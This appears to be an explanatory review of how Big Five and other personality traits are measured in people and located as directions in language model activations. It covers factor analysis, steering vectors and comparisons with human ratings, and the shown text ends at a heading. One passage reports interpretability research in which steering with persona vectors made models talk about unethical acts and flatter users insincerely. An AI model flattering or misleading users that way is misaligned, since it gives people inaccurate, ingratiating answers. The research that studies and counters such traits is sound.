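# Big Five and other psychometric personality directions in language model activations

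## Personality traits, questionnaires and directions in activations

Personality psychology studies lasting differences between people, such as how talkative, careful or easily upset they are. Psychometrics, the science of building and checking psychological tests, turns these differences into numbers. Its best-known description of personality is the Big Five, five broad traits that psychologists usually measure with questionnaires. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from enormous amounts of human text, and what they write can come across as warm, nervous or domineering. Researchers first studied this by giving the models personality questionnaires. More recently, they have begun looking for traces of the same traits in the numbers a model computes while it reads and writes. They also alter those numbers to see whether the model's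 apparent personality changes.

### From trait words to the Big Five

The Big Five were derived from dictionary words that describe personality. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) traces them to the lexical hypothesis, the idea that most of the personality differences that matter in social life have become words. If people often need to describe someone who doesn't return borrowed tools, for example, their language will end up with a word like "unreliable". Researchers can therefore start from a long but finite list of differences. Language models learn from the same vocabulary, so they are a reasonable place to look for personality structure.

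In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an unabridged English dictionary and collected almost 18,000 terms that could distinguish one person's behavior from another's. Many of these name passing states ("afraid") or judgments of a person ("excellent", "irritating"). About 4,500 name stable traits. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell cut the 4,500 down to 35 variables, mostly because factor analysis of a larger set was impractical at the time.

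Factor analysis starts from correlations between ratings. If people who get high ratings for "talkative" also tend to get high ratings for "outgoing" and low ones for "quiet", a single underlying difference may lie behind all of these words. The method assumes a small number of unobserved factors and writes each rating as a weighted sum of them plus a remainder:

rating of person *p* on word *w* = λ₁F₁ + λ₂F₂ + … + remainder

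Each F is the person's standing on one factor, and each λ, called a loading, is the weight of that factor in the word. When two words share just one factor, their correlation under the model equals the product of their loadings. John and colleagues give loadings from a study in which ten psychologists described each of 280 people. On the extraversion factor, "talkative" had a loading of .85, "outgoing" .82 and "quiet" −.83. A one-factor model would therefore predict a correlation of about .70 between "talkative" and "outgoing", and about −.71 between "talkative" and "quiet". The analyst looks for a few factors that reproduce the observed correlations well, and only afterwards names each factor by interpreting its high-loading words.

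Cattell thought he had found 12 factors, but other researchers could not recover them from his correlation tables. Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalyzed data from eight samples in 1961 and found five strong, recurring factors. Lewis Goldberg named them the "Big Five" in 1981 to stress that each one is broad and sums up many narrower characteristics.

The five factors could have been a product of Cattell's 35 variables, so Goldberg had people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives. The same five factors appeared, and they barely changed when he allowed for more than five. In his follow-up work with 475 common adjectives, peer ratings gave almost the same structure as self-ratings. Dutch researchers also found five replicable factors, although their fifth leaned toward unconventionality and rebelliousness rather than intellect and imagination, as in English.

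The table gives each trait with its meaning and some of the adjectives that judges assigned to its two ends, following John and colleagues.

| Trait | What it covers | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | An energetic approach to people and the world | quiet, reserved, shy | talkative, assertive, energetic |
| Agreeableness | A cooperative, caring attitude to others, as against antagonism | cold, quarrelsome, fault-finding | sympathetic, kind, trusting |
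| Conscientiousness | Control of impulses in the service of tasks and rules | careless, disorderly, irresponsible | organized, thorough, reliable |
| Neuroticism | A tendency to negative emotion, as against an even temper | stable, calm, contented | tense, anxious, moody |
| Openness | Breadth, depth and originality of mental life | commonplace, simple, narrow interests | imaginative, original, curious |

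All of this evidence concerns how people describe people. It is strong evidence about descriptions but much weaker evidence about psychological mechanisms. The same limit applies to language models, because a model trained on millions of descriptions of people could have learned that "kind" goes with "sympathetic" without tending to act kindly itself.

The five traits are also modestly correlated with each other. In *The Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, John and Srivastava (1999) analyzed the scores of 462 people on three Big Five questionnaires and compared a statistical model that allowed the traits to correlate with one that did not. Allowing the ten possible correlations clearly improved the fit, reducing the misfit statistic χ² from 783 to 583.

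If neuroticism is reverse-scored as emotional stability, the correlations between the Big Five traits tend to be positive, and a further factor analysis of the five trait scores can yield a single factor on which all five load. Psychologists call it the general factor of personality. Someone who scores high on it is friendly, diligent, calm, outgoing and curious. Psychologists disagree about whether this is a real disposition. It could also arise because people rate themselves, or someone they like, as good on every trait. The same ambiguity can come up in a model, where one direction for "an admirable person" would raise four of the Big Five scores and lower neuroticism.

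### How the questionnaires work

The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short statements that complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who…". The respondent rates each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Eight of the statements measure extraversion. An answer of 4 to "is talkative" counts as 4. Agreeing with "tends to be quiet" indicates low extraversion, so that statement is reverse-keyed. The scorer subtracts the answer from 6, so an answer of 2 counts as 4. The extraversion score is the mean of the eight values.

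Reverse-keyed items guard against respondents who agree with everything. Three of the eight extraversion items are reversed, so a respondent who answers 5 throughout scores (5 × 5 + 3 × 1) / 8 = 3.5. John and colleagues also describe a direct check, which is to average the answers to 16 pairs of opposite statements. A high average means that the respondent agrees regardless of content. When an intervention on a language model changes its scores, it may have just made the model pick higher numbers regardless of content.

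The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public-domain collection of more than 3,000 statements and over 250 scales built from them. Many studies of language models use it because anyone may copy or reword its items. Its *New IPIP 50 item scale* has ten statements for each of the Big Five, among them "Am the life of the party" and the reverse-keyed "Don't talk a lot". Answers run from "very inaccurate" (1) to "very accurate" (5). Users add up the values, following the pool's scoring page, *Converting IPIP Item Responses to Scale Scores*, so a ten-item scale runs from 10 to 50. The fourth scale measures emotional stability, and "Get stressed out easily" counts against it, so a high score corresponds to a low neuroticism score on the BFI.

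The Short Dark Triad is the usual short questionnaire for socially aversive traits. It measures Machiavellianism (calculating manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and a need for admiration) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness) as they vary in the general population, not as clinical diagnoses. Each trait has nine statements, rated on a five-point agreement scale. Agreeing with "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way" raises the Machiavellianism score. "I hate being the center of attention" is a reverse-keyed narcissism item, so strong disagreement with it counts as 5.

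Researchers who give such a test to a language model have to make some decisions that don't arise with human respondents. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested 18 models and put every statement in a separate prompt, so that earlier statements could not affect later answers. They took the model's answer to be whichever permitted option, such as "1" to "5", it assigned the highest probability, rather than letting it write freely. To get a spread of scores from one model, they varied the wording of the instructions and added short biographies to the prompt ("I like to remodel homes").

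Serapio-García and colleagues then checked reliability and construct validity, as psychologists do for any test. A test is reliable if its measurements are consistent, for instance if the items for one trait agree with each other. It has construct validity if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure, which researchers judge by how its scores relate to other tests and outcomes. They also point out that a model could answer consistently and still not behave as its answers suggest.

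### Activations and the residual stream

Researchers can give a language model a questionnaire and study its answers, or they can read its internal state, which requires a rough understanding of how the model works.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and from the lists of earlier tokens, then adds the result back to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. The model's activations are the numbers computed along the way. The residual stream is the running list that the layers add to, and most researchers look for personality traits there. In Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion parameters that appears in many of these studies,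 the residual stream holds 3,584 numbers for each token.

A list of 3,584 numbers is also a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. Researchers in this field assume that a concept such as "outgoing" corresponds to a direction in that space, so that the further a point lies in that direction, the more strongly the text expresses the concept. When the concept is a personality trait, a vector pointing in that direction is called a trait direction. The assumption has worked well for several other concepts, but each trait needs its own test. Testing requires access to the inside of the model, so researchers mostly use models whose weights anyone can download, which are far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

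### Extracting a direction and steering with it

Suppose a toy model had only three numbers in its residual stream, and a researcher wanted a direction for extraversion. She has the model write two passages as an outgoing character and two as a withdrawn one, picks a layer, and averages the activations over the tokens of each passage. Say she gets:

- outgoing: (4, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 3), with mean (3, 2, 3)
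- withdrawn: (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0), with mean (1, 1, 1)

The extraversion direction is the difference of means, the high-trait average minus the low-trait average: (3, 2, 3) − (1, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 2). Passages also differ in subject and style, but averaging over enough varied passages should roughly cancel those differences. If the passages aren't varied enough, for example because all the outgoing ones are set at parties, the direction will partly represent the party setting.

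To find where a new activation lies along the direction, the researcher projects it onto the direction. She multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction, adds the products and divides by the direction's length, which here is √(2² + 1² + 2²) = 3. An activation of (1, 0, 2) has a projection of (2 + 0 + 4) / 3 = 2. The outgoing average projects to about 4.7 and the withdrawn average to about 1.7, so this activation lies close to the withdrawn end.

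Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

The multiple α is the steering coefficient. With α = 1, the activation (1, 0, 2) becomes (3, 1, 4) and its projection rises from 2 to 5, a little past the outgoing average. With α = −1, it becomes (−1, −1, 0) and its projection falls to −1, well below anything in the withdrawn passages. The later layers then compute with the altered activation, which changes the probabilities of the next token. If the direction works as the researcher hopes, the text becomes more outgoing with a positive α and more withdrawn with a negative one, but the arithmetic guarantees only the change in projection. A large α can push the activations so far from their usual range that the model writes nonsense.

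A linear probe is another way to find a direction. It is a simple regression or classifier trained to predict the trait from the activations, and it computes

predicted score = w · h + b

where h is the activation, w a list of learned weights, b a constant, and the dot stands for multiplying matching numbers and adding up. The weights w form a direction too, but often a different one from the difference of means. In the toy data, a probe could ignore the first two numbers and call a passage outgoing whenever the third exceeds 2.5. It would classify all four passages correctly with the direction (0, 0, 1).

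Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is the sum of the products of their matching components, divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. The cosine similarity between the probe's direction, (0, 0, 1), and the difference of means, (2, 1, 2), is 2 / (1 × 3), or about 0.67. The two directions sort the same passages equally well, but steering with them would change the activations in quite different ways.

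Cosine similarity can also compare the directions of two traits. If the toy model's agreeableness direction were (2, 2, −1), its cosine similarity with the extraversion direction would be (4 + 2 − 2) / (3 × 3), or about 0.44. Adding the extraversion direction once would then move an activation 3 units along extraversion and about 1.3 units along agreeableness. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a similarity of 0.44 there would suggest that the two directions share something.

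### The persona-vector recipe

Writing contrasting passages by hand for every trait is slow, and the result depends on who writes them. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the process in research from Anthropic's fellows program, which Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) summarizes. Many later studies adapt their method. A researcher supplies a trait and describes it in ordinary language, and a pipeline generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviors from the model, such as evil and harmless answers. The model responds to both kinds of prompt, and an LLM judge, a language model that scores text, rates how strongly each response shows the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations of responses that show the trait and those that do not.

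Chen's team studied Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, focusing on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). They also ran experiments with politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. None of these is a Big Five trait, and the researchers chose them partly for their bearing on safety. To check the vectors, they used them to steer the models. Adding the "evil" vector made the models talk about unethical acts, and adding the "sycophancy" vector made them flatter the user. The projection onto a vector also rose before the model started its answer, which let the researchers predict how the answer would turn out.

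When the team trained bad traits into a model and then steered against them by subtracting the matching vectors, the traits weakened, but the model also did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A steered model that scores differently on a personality test may therefore also be somewhat less capable.

Later researchers have adapted the method to psychological traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a Big Five version with ten vectors, one for each end of each trait. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) subtract one end of a scale from the other, using pairs such as joyful and miserable.

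For each end, Geng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct write 150 responses, three for each combination of ten scenarios and five fictional characters known for the quality. They used characters because the model often failed to act out unpleasant traits when the prompt contained only the trait word. A judge scored every response from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those above 70 or below 30. They averaged the activations at layer 20 over the tokens of each response, then over the responses for each end.

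The vector for a trait depends on choices such as which layer and tokens to use, what to contrast with what, and how strictly to filter. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different vectors as the "agreeableness direction".

### Decoding, arrangement and control

Claims that a model "represents personality" run together three things that need separate evidence.

Decoding is the claim that the activations contain information about a trait. A probe shows this if it predicts the trait in texts not seen in training. This is the easiest claim to establish and the least surprising. Outgoing and withdrawn characters use different words, and a model has to keep track of words to continue a text, so a probe may detect only this difference in words. Successful decoding also doesn't show that the model uses the information. In the toy example, the probe that reads only the third number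 would remain perfectly accurate even if no later layer used that number.

Arrangement is the claim that the directions for different traits are related to each other in the same way as the traits are in human data. Researchers test this by extracting directions for many traits, computing the similarity of every pair, and comparing these similarities with the correlations between human ratings of the same traits. A single vector cannot test this claim, however well it works. A good match is impressive when the traits are numerous and varied, but it could also occur if the model had learned only the meanings of the words. For example, such a model would place "kind" and "warm" close together because they are near-synonyms.

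Control is the claim that moving the activations along a direction changes what the model does. Steering tests this claim, and the evidence is strongest when the experiment also tries a random vector of the same length, measures traits that should not change, and checks that the text still makes sense. Changing the model's questionnaire answers is the least demanding result, changing how a judge rates its writing is more demanding, and changing its decisions in a task with something at stake is the most demanding. Even successful steering doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when it isn't being steered, because adding a vector can produce activations that ordinary text never would.

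Each claim can be true without the others. All five directions might steer the model well even if the angles between them don't resemble the correlations between traits in people. Directions that closely match those correlations might also barely change the output when added one at a time.

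## Factor analysis of personality words

Psychologists derived the Big Five from correlations between adjectives, so researchers can look for the same traits in a language model by repeating the analysis there. A human study starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each adjective, and factors the correlations between the columns. A language model has no people to fill the rows, so researchers have to use something else. Their choices differ a lot, which is one reason why some find five traits, some three and some none.

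Most of these studies use principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. It finds the weighted combination of columns that captures the most variance in the table, then the combination that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. These combinations are called components, and each adjective has a loading on every component, as it would on a factor.

### Filling in blanks with DeBERTa

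*Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) is the earliest and most thorough of the studies. It used DeBERTa, a Microsoft model that fills in blanks in a text instead of continuing it. Cutler and Condon took 435 familiar adjectives from a 1996 study by Gerard Saucier and Lewis Goldberg, who had found the Big Five in 899 self-ratings and peer ratings on those words. Using the same adjectives let them compare the model with people word by word.

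For each adjective, Cutler and Condon gave DeBERTa the sentence "Those close to me say I have a ___ ___ and kind personality", with the adjective in place of "kind". The model turns each blank into a vector of 1,024 numbers, from which it predicts the missing word. They averaged the vectors of the two blanks and used the result as the adjective's column in their table. The table's rows are therefore the 1,024 coordinates, and two adjectives correlate strongly if DeBERTa makes similar predictions for the words beside them. Using the blanks also allows all adjectives to be treated the same way, even though DeBERTa splits longer words such as "condescending" into pieces.

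The 435 adjectives form 94,395 pairs. In 75.1% of the pairs, the correlation had the same sign in DeBERTa as in the human ratings. Most of the mismatches involved human correlations too close to zero to have a reliable sign. The correlations in DeBERTa were stronger, with an average absolute value of .248, compared with .086 in the human ratings. Cutler and Condon attribute the difference to noise in the human ratings.

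### Tucker's congruence coefficient

Matching signs don't show that the components are the same. For that, Cutler and Condon used Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares the loadings of the same adjectives on two components, *x* and *y*:

φ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² × Σ yᵢ²)

This is the formula for cosine similarity, applied to loadings. Suppose a human component has loadings of .8 for "kind", −.6 for "cold" and 0 for "talkative", while a model's component has .6, −.6 and .5. The products add up to .48 + .36 + 0 = .84. The sums of squares are 1 and .97, so φ = .84 / √.97, or about .85. If the model's loading for "talkative" were 0, φ would rise to .99, because the model's component would no longer include talkativeness, which is absent from the human one.

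Cutler and Condon treat components as identical when their congruence coefficient is above .95 and as fairly similar when it is from .85 to .94. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* points out that such cutoffs are mostly rules of thumb. Researchers have proposed values from .80 to .95. Significance tests help little, because a coefficient below .80 can be statistically significant even when the factors clearly differ.

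### Three traits out of five

The first three components in DeBERTa matched the first three in the human ratings with coefficients of .89, .79 and .79. By the guideline Cutler and Condon adopted, only the first is a fair match, so their description of the two structures as "highly similar" is somewhat overstated.

That comparison used unrotated components, which are not quite the Big Five. Psychologists usually rotate components before naming them, which redistributes the explained variance among the components without changing the total. Varimax, a common method, rotates them so that each tends to have a few large loadings and many small ones. In the human data, varimax shifted variance from the first component to the last three. Of the five, only extraversion stayed much the same (.97).

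When Cutler and Condon rotated DeBERTa's components too, agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness matched their human counterparts with coefficients between .79 and .85. Neuroticism and openness did not form separate components. The unrotated fourth component mixed them, with high loadings for "introspective", "philosophical" and "emotional". The fifth was hard to interpret, and only seven of the 435 adjectives had their largest loading on it.

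The first component explained nearly as much variance as the next two combined. Averaged across eight wordings of the sentence, the five components explained 20.0%, 12.6%, 9.3%, 5.4% and 4.5% of the variance. In total, five components explained about 52% of the variance in DeBERTa and 22.4% in the human ratings.

Cutler and Condon interpret this first component as agreeableness. The words with the highest loadings, "amiable" (.83), "sincere" (.81) and "generous" (.80), fit that interpretation, but "intelligent" has a loading of .77 and has little to do with agreeableness. Since all four words are complimentary, the component may be closer to the general factor of personality, which runs from undesirable to desirable traits. Van der Linden, Cutler and colleagues (2025) looked for that factor directly in *The general factor of personality (GFP) in natural language*, using language models and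 three classic word lists. They found a general factor of social desirability that correlated at .86 with the general factor in Saucier and Goldberg's ratings.

Cutler and Condon had tried numerous models and sentences before settling on these, and they acknowledge that this could bias the result. They therefore varied each choice in turn:

- **Words.** The first three components reappeared with 83 adjectives from a learner's dictionary, with 1,710 adjectives, and with the 17,913 distinct terms on Allport and Odbert's list.
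- **Sentences.** Seven of the eight wordings gave the same first three components, including one about in-laws and one about an arch enemy.
- **Models.** The choice of model mattered much more. Large versions of DeBERTa and the related RoBERTa recovered agreeableness and extraversion at .73 to .79 and conscientiousness at .61 to .68. Small compressed models did badly, and a model trained to detect toxic comments produced just one dimension. None of the 18 models had a separate component for neuroticism or openness.

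Neuroticism and openness are also weaker in the human data. When Cutler and Condon extracted components from the ratings one at a time, the first two or three barely changed as they added more. They conclude that there is only a weak case for counting neuroticism and openness among the broadest dimensions of personality, though they don't dispute that both are valid traits.

### Log-probabilities and preset personalities

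Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024) report all five factors in a later study, *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*. Each row of their data represents a personal story. They showed a model the story, asked for one adjective that describes the author's personality, and recorded the log-probability of each of 100 adjectives that Goldberg had chosen as markers of the Big Five. Log-probabilities are closer to zero for more likely words. For an adjective of several tokens, they added the tokens' log-probabilities.

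In the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, the average log-probability ran from −5.7 for "introverted" to −20.0 for "unenvious". Much of that gap reflects how common the words are, so Suh and colleagues centered the table to leave only the differences between stories. They then applied singular value decomposition:

X̃ = UΣVᵀ

X̃ is the centered table, with one row per story and one column per adjective. V holds the adjectives' loadings, U holds each story's position on each dimension, and Σ holds the singular values, which give the sizes of the dimensions. A dimension's share of the variance is its squared singular value divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. On a centered table, this procedure is equivalent to principal component analysis.

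The first five dimensions explained 74.3% of the variance, and the singular values dropped clearly after the fifth. Suh and colleagues matched the dimensions, in order, to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness. The sign of a story's position on the first dimension identified its author as extraverted or introverted with 89.9% accuracy. Accuracy for the other four traits ranged from 72.6% to 81.7%.

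The loadings are much less tidy. The adjective with the largest loading on the supposed extraversion dimension is "careless" (.268), followed by "energetic" and "disorganized". The ten most extreme adjectives at one end of the openness dimension include "anxious", "withdrawn" and "distrustful" but none of Goldberg's openness words. "Creative" and "imaginative" are at the other end, next to "daring" and "energetic". Suh and colleagues matched the dimensions to the Big Five by inspecting signs and large loadings, which is a looser standard than congruence with human factors.

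A more serious problem is that the stories came from an earlier project in which researchers told GPT-4 to write as invented characters who were high or low on each of the Big Five traits. GPT-4 wrote ten stories for each of the 32 combinations, and 208 remained after the researchers removed those that mentioned traits explicitly. This design puts five nearly independent differences into the stories, and the decomposition then finds about five large differences. The study shows that Llama models can pick up Big Five traits from stories that never name them, but it is poor evidence that the models would arrive at five traits by themselves.

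Suh and colleagues also compared ways of predicting the traits of unseen authors. With Llama-3.1-70B, the unsupervised dimensions averaged 79.1% accuracy, and a regression trained on the trait labels averaged 91.2%. Chat versions of the models often did worse than base versions on the unsupervised test, but this comparison is unreliable because the published figures for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x22B are identical on every trait for both methods. At least one set is probably a copying error.

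### Clustering the adjectives

Other researchers have grouped the adjectives instead of factoring them. They start from embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meanings of words, and group them with K-means. This algorithm places a chosen number of centers among the vectors, assigns each word to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its words, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers choose the number of groups using a silhouette score, which is high when words are close to their own group and far from the next nearest one.

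In *Embedded Personalities*, Müller and Degaetano-Ortlieb (2025) clustered 100 adjectives using Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers. Five clusters gave the best silhouette score, and they roughly matched the Big Five. Some placements were odd, such as "dominant" among the neuroticism words and "curious" among the extraversion words.

However, they had chosen 20 adjectives for each trait. Half of the 100 came from earlier research, and the rest came from asking ChatGPT-4o for Big Five adjectives. A list made of five sets of near-synonyms will tend to fall into five clusters whether or not personality has five factors. They also report that the clusters differ significantly on the three main components of the vectors, but K-means separates words by their vectors, so a significant difference was almost certain. They plan a comparison with randomly chosen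 adjectives, which would be a much better test.

Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, clustered 2,818 adjectives from the classic lists without sorting them in advance. They embedded each adjective without a surrounding sentence, using a model that its developer had fine-tuned on personality text. Silhouette scores were best with six clusters, none of which looked like a Big Five trait. The tightest cluster contained "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent", "unintelligent" and "unlikable", which all have a negative prefix as well as a negative meaning. Other embedding models and clustering methods gave similar results.

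K-means is a poor way to find the Big Five in such a list, because each trait has two ends. "Talkative" and "quiet" both belong to extraversion, with loadings of opposite sign. K-means can't represent opposite signs, so it must put the two words either in the same cluster, as if they were alike, or in different clusters, as if they were unrelated. A perfect Big Five structure might well produce ten clusters, one for each end of each trait. Müller and Degaetano-Ortlieb avoided this problem, perhaps unintentionally, because their list has words for only one end of each trait ("organized" but not "careless").

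Bouguettaya and Stuart also tested how well their clusters fit 300 questionnaire items from the International Personality Item Pool. Big Five groups built from 50 marker adjectives had an average similarity of .312 to the nearest items, against .308 for the six clusters. They interpret this as favoring the Big Five, but the difference is only .004, and the marker adjectives came from the same item pool. Their null result is evidence against one shortcut for finding personality structure, but it doesn't contradict Cutler and Condon, who used components rather than clusters and put every adjective in a sentence.

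### A population of simulated people

*Applying Psychometrics to Large Language Model Simulated Populations* (Mercer, Martin and Swatton, 2025) came closest to the original human design by using simulated people as respondents. It repeated the 2004 study behind HEXACO, a six-factor rival of the Big Five that adds honesty-humility and redefines neuroticism as emotionality. In that study, 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. Mercer and colleagues had GPT-4 write 310 short biographies, with occupations matched to the census of England and Wales, and then rate itself as each character on a nearly identical list of adjectives.

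Six factors explained 19.71% of the variance, close to the 20.16% in the human study, but only dishonesty, introversion and disagreeableness were clearly recognizable. Conscientiousness and emotionality appeared only in solutions with more factors. The researchers preferred a ten-factor solution, which explained 22.51% of the variance. It split emotionality into three factors, one of them largely about gender, with "womanly" at one end and "gentlemanlike" at the other.

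They chose ten because that solution had the highest average Cronbach's alpha (.73), a measure of how consistently the items of a scale vary together. Some factors in the smaller solutions had negative alphas, down to −.56. A negative alpha often results from combining items from opposite ends of a scale without reversing any of them. That may have happened here, since alphas were high for factors whose leading words nearly all pointed the same way, such as introversion, and low for factors that combined words like "messy" with opposites like "overneat". If so, two-ended factors had low alphas because of how they were scored, and the case for ten is weaker than it looks.

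The factors also depended on the characters sampled. In an earlier set of biographies, GPT-4 had given the characters mild flaws such as bad time management. Those characters all gave the same answers to 44 adjectives, including "deceitful" and "dishonest", and no honesty factor appeared. When the researchers obtained worse flaws for the main population, dishonesty became the largest factor. A trait that doesn't vary can't produce a factor in a human sample either, but here the amount of variation depended on the researchers' instructions.

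### Why the answers differ

| Study | What fills the rows | Method | Number of dimensions, and why | Match with human traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutler and Condon | 1,024 coordinates, adjective in a sentence | Components, unrotated and varimax | 5, to match the human study | 3 of the Big Five |
| Suh and colleagues | 208 stories with preset traits | Components, unrotated | 5, drop in singular values | All 5, loosely |
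| Müller and Degaetano-Ortlieb | 300 coordinates, fixed word vector | K-means | 5, silhouette score | All 5, with words chosen by trait |
| Bouguettaya and Stuart | 768 coordinates, adjective alone | K-means | 6, silhouette score | None |
| Mercer and colleagues | 310 simulated people | Components, promax | 10, average alpha | All 6 HEXACO themes, some of them split |

The choice of words explains more of the difference between the studies' results than context does. Both studies that report all of the Big Five used 100 adjectives already sorted by trait. Context can't be the main explanation, since the study with fixed vectors found five clusters and the one with a more modern model found none. Context does matter for some words, though. "Patient" can mean a calm person or a person in hospital, and a fixed vector blends the two, whereas DeBERTa placed "transparent" near "candid" and "frank"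 when the sentence was about personality.

The lack of rotation probably explains some of the untidiness in Suh and colleagues' loadings. An unrotated first component captures as much variance as possible, even if that means combining "careless" with "energetic". Varimax rotation might have separated these words, but it keeps components uncorrelated. Mercer and colleagues used promax, which allows components to correlate, as the Big Five do in people.

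No rule settles how many factors there are. An analyst who asks for five components will get five, even if the fifth is as empty as the one in DeBERTa. In the HEXACO replication, the plot of component sizes suggested five factors, but alpha suggested ten. Percentages of variance don't settle the number either, because 74% of the variance in 100 marker adjectives, across stories built from five traits, isn't comparable with 20% of the variance in 1,710 adjectives. It is more convincing when a component recurs across different words, sentences and models. Only agreeableness (or general desirability), extraversion and conscientiousness do well on that test.

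### Meaning, people and activations

Even a perfect match between words would not establish whether it reflects how words are used or which traits people have. "Tall" and "heavy" mean different things, yet tall people tend to be heavier, which is a fact about bodies rather than word meanings. The Big Five are supposed to be facts of this kind, about which traits occur together in people, but the correlations in DeBERTa and Word2Vec concern how words are used. The same problem applies to the simulated people, because GPT-4 wrote both the biographies and the ratings, so the correlations between their traits come from associations that GPT-4 learned from text.

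Human ratings may have the same weakness. In the 1970s, Roy D'Andrade and Richard Shweder argued that people rating a friend partly report which words they associate with each other. Cutler and Condon accept that most of the signal shared across raters seems to come from word meaning. They see this as support for the lexical hypothesis and suspect that much of the apparent noise in the ratings is real personality. We can't tell from word data which view is right, because ratings and meanings would agree under either one. The same doubt applies to embeddings of value-survey items.

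The studies also provide little evidence about how a model works inside. Suh and colleagues measured output probabilities, but two separate internal processes, one for anxiety and one for social withdrawal, could raise the probabilities of the same adjectives and look like a single dimension in the output. Cutler and Condon used activations, but from a model that fills in blanks, and they did not alter the activations to test whether the model's predictions would change. A later study compares trait directions in activations with human ratings for 385 traits.

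## Comparing trait geometry in activations with human ratings

Two studies compare the similarities between a model's trait directions with the correlations between the same traits in people's ratings. Geng and colleagues used ratings of fictional characters. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) used students' answers to questionnaires about themselves.

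### The Mantel test

Both studies measure the match between the tables with the Mantel correlation. Here is an example with four traits, which form six pairs, and invented numbers:

| Pair | Correlation in human ratings | Similarity of directions in the model |
|---|---|---|
| warm, cheerful | .8 | .6 |
| clever, precise | .6 | .5 |
| warm, clever | .1 | .2 |
| warm, precise | 0 | −.1 |
| cheerful, clever | .2 | .1 |
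| cheerful, precise | −.1 | −.1 |

The Mantel correlation, .97 here, is the ordinary correlation between the two columns of numbers. It would still be .97 if all the similarities in the model were half as large, so a high value doesn't mean that the relationships are as strong in the model as in the human ratings.

The six pairs are not independent, because each trait appears in three of them, so a standard significance test that assumes independence is unsuitable. The Mantel test shuffles the trait labels in one table and recomputes the correlation. For example, swapping "cheerful" and "clever" in the model's table lowers the correlation from .97 to −.36. The p-value is the share of orderings that match at least as well as the real one. Four traits have only 24 orderings, and two of them qualify: the real one and the one that swaps "warm" and "cheerful", which gives a correlation of .99.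 The p-value is therefore 2/24, or about .08, despite the high correlation. Studies with many traits can rule out chance much more firmly because they have more possible orderings.

### 385 traits and two thousand fictional characters

The human ratings in the first study come from an online quiz by the Open Source Psychometrics Project. Volunteers pick fictional worlds they know and rate characters from them on scales between two opposites, such as cowardly and brave. Each volunteer rates about 20 combinations of character and scale, and 3.4 million volunteers produced 77.4 million ratings.

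Geng and colleagues dropped scales about things like age, looks and occupation, and scales with too few characters near either end. For each of 2,000 characters, they averaged the volunteers' ratings on each remaining scale. Two scales correlate strongly if the characters who score high on one also score high on the other. When they split the volunteers at random into two halves, the resulting tables correlated at .998, so noise in the ratings hardly affects the comparison.

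For each scale, they also extracted a direction from Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, using responses in which the model acted out the two ends. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios, which never mentioned the trait, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the responses. Four people rated 100 responses without knowing which end the prompt had asked for. Of the responses that passed the judge's filter, the raters found that 79% showed the intended end, 15% were ambiguous and 6% showed the opposite end. Enough usable responses remained for 385 scales, giving 73,920 pairs of scales.

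The Mantel correlation between the two tables was .765. Across 10,000 shuffles, the correlations were centered on zero with a standard deviation of .0037, and none came close to .765.

Near-synonyms make part of this match trivial. To remove them, Geng and colleagues linked any two scales whose human ratings had a correlation of at least .8, positive or negative, grouped scales connected by a chain of links, and dropped all pairs within a group. About 79% of the pairs remained, and their Mantel correlation was .708. However, words such as "diligent" and "knowledgeable" can be related in meaning without being synonyms. Comparing ordinary word embeddings of the same trait words with the human ratings would show how much of the .708 could come from meaning alone, but the researchers don't report this comparison.

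The match also varies between traits. For each scale, they correlated its row in the human table with its row in the model's table. The median correlation was .80, and the best match was empath–psychopath (.92). The worst matches included activist–nonpartisan (−.14) and Coke–Pepsi (.10). They attribute such poor matches to scales that apply to few characters or rely on vague cultural stereotypes. That explanation fits Coke–Pepsi, but it fits aloof–obsessed (−.02) and leisurely–hurried (.15) less well, because those are fairly ordinary descriptions of people.

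### Character names in the prompts

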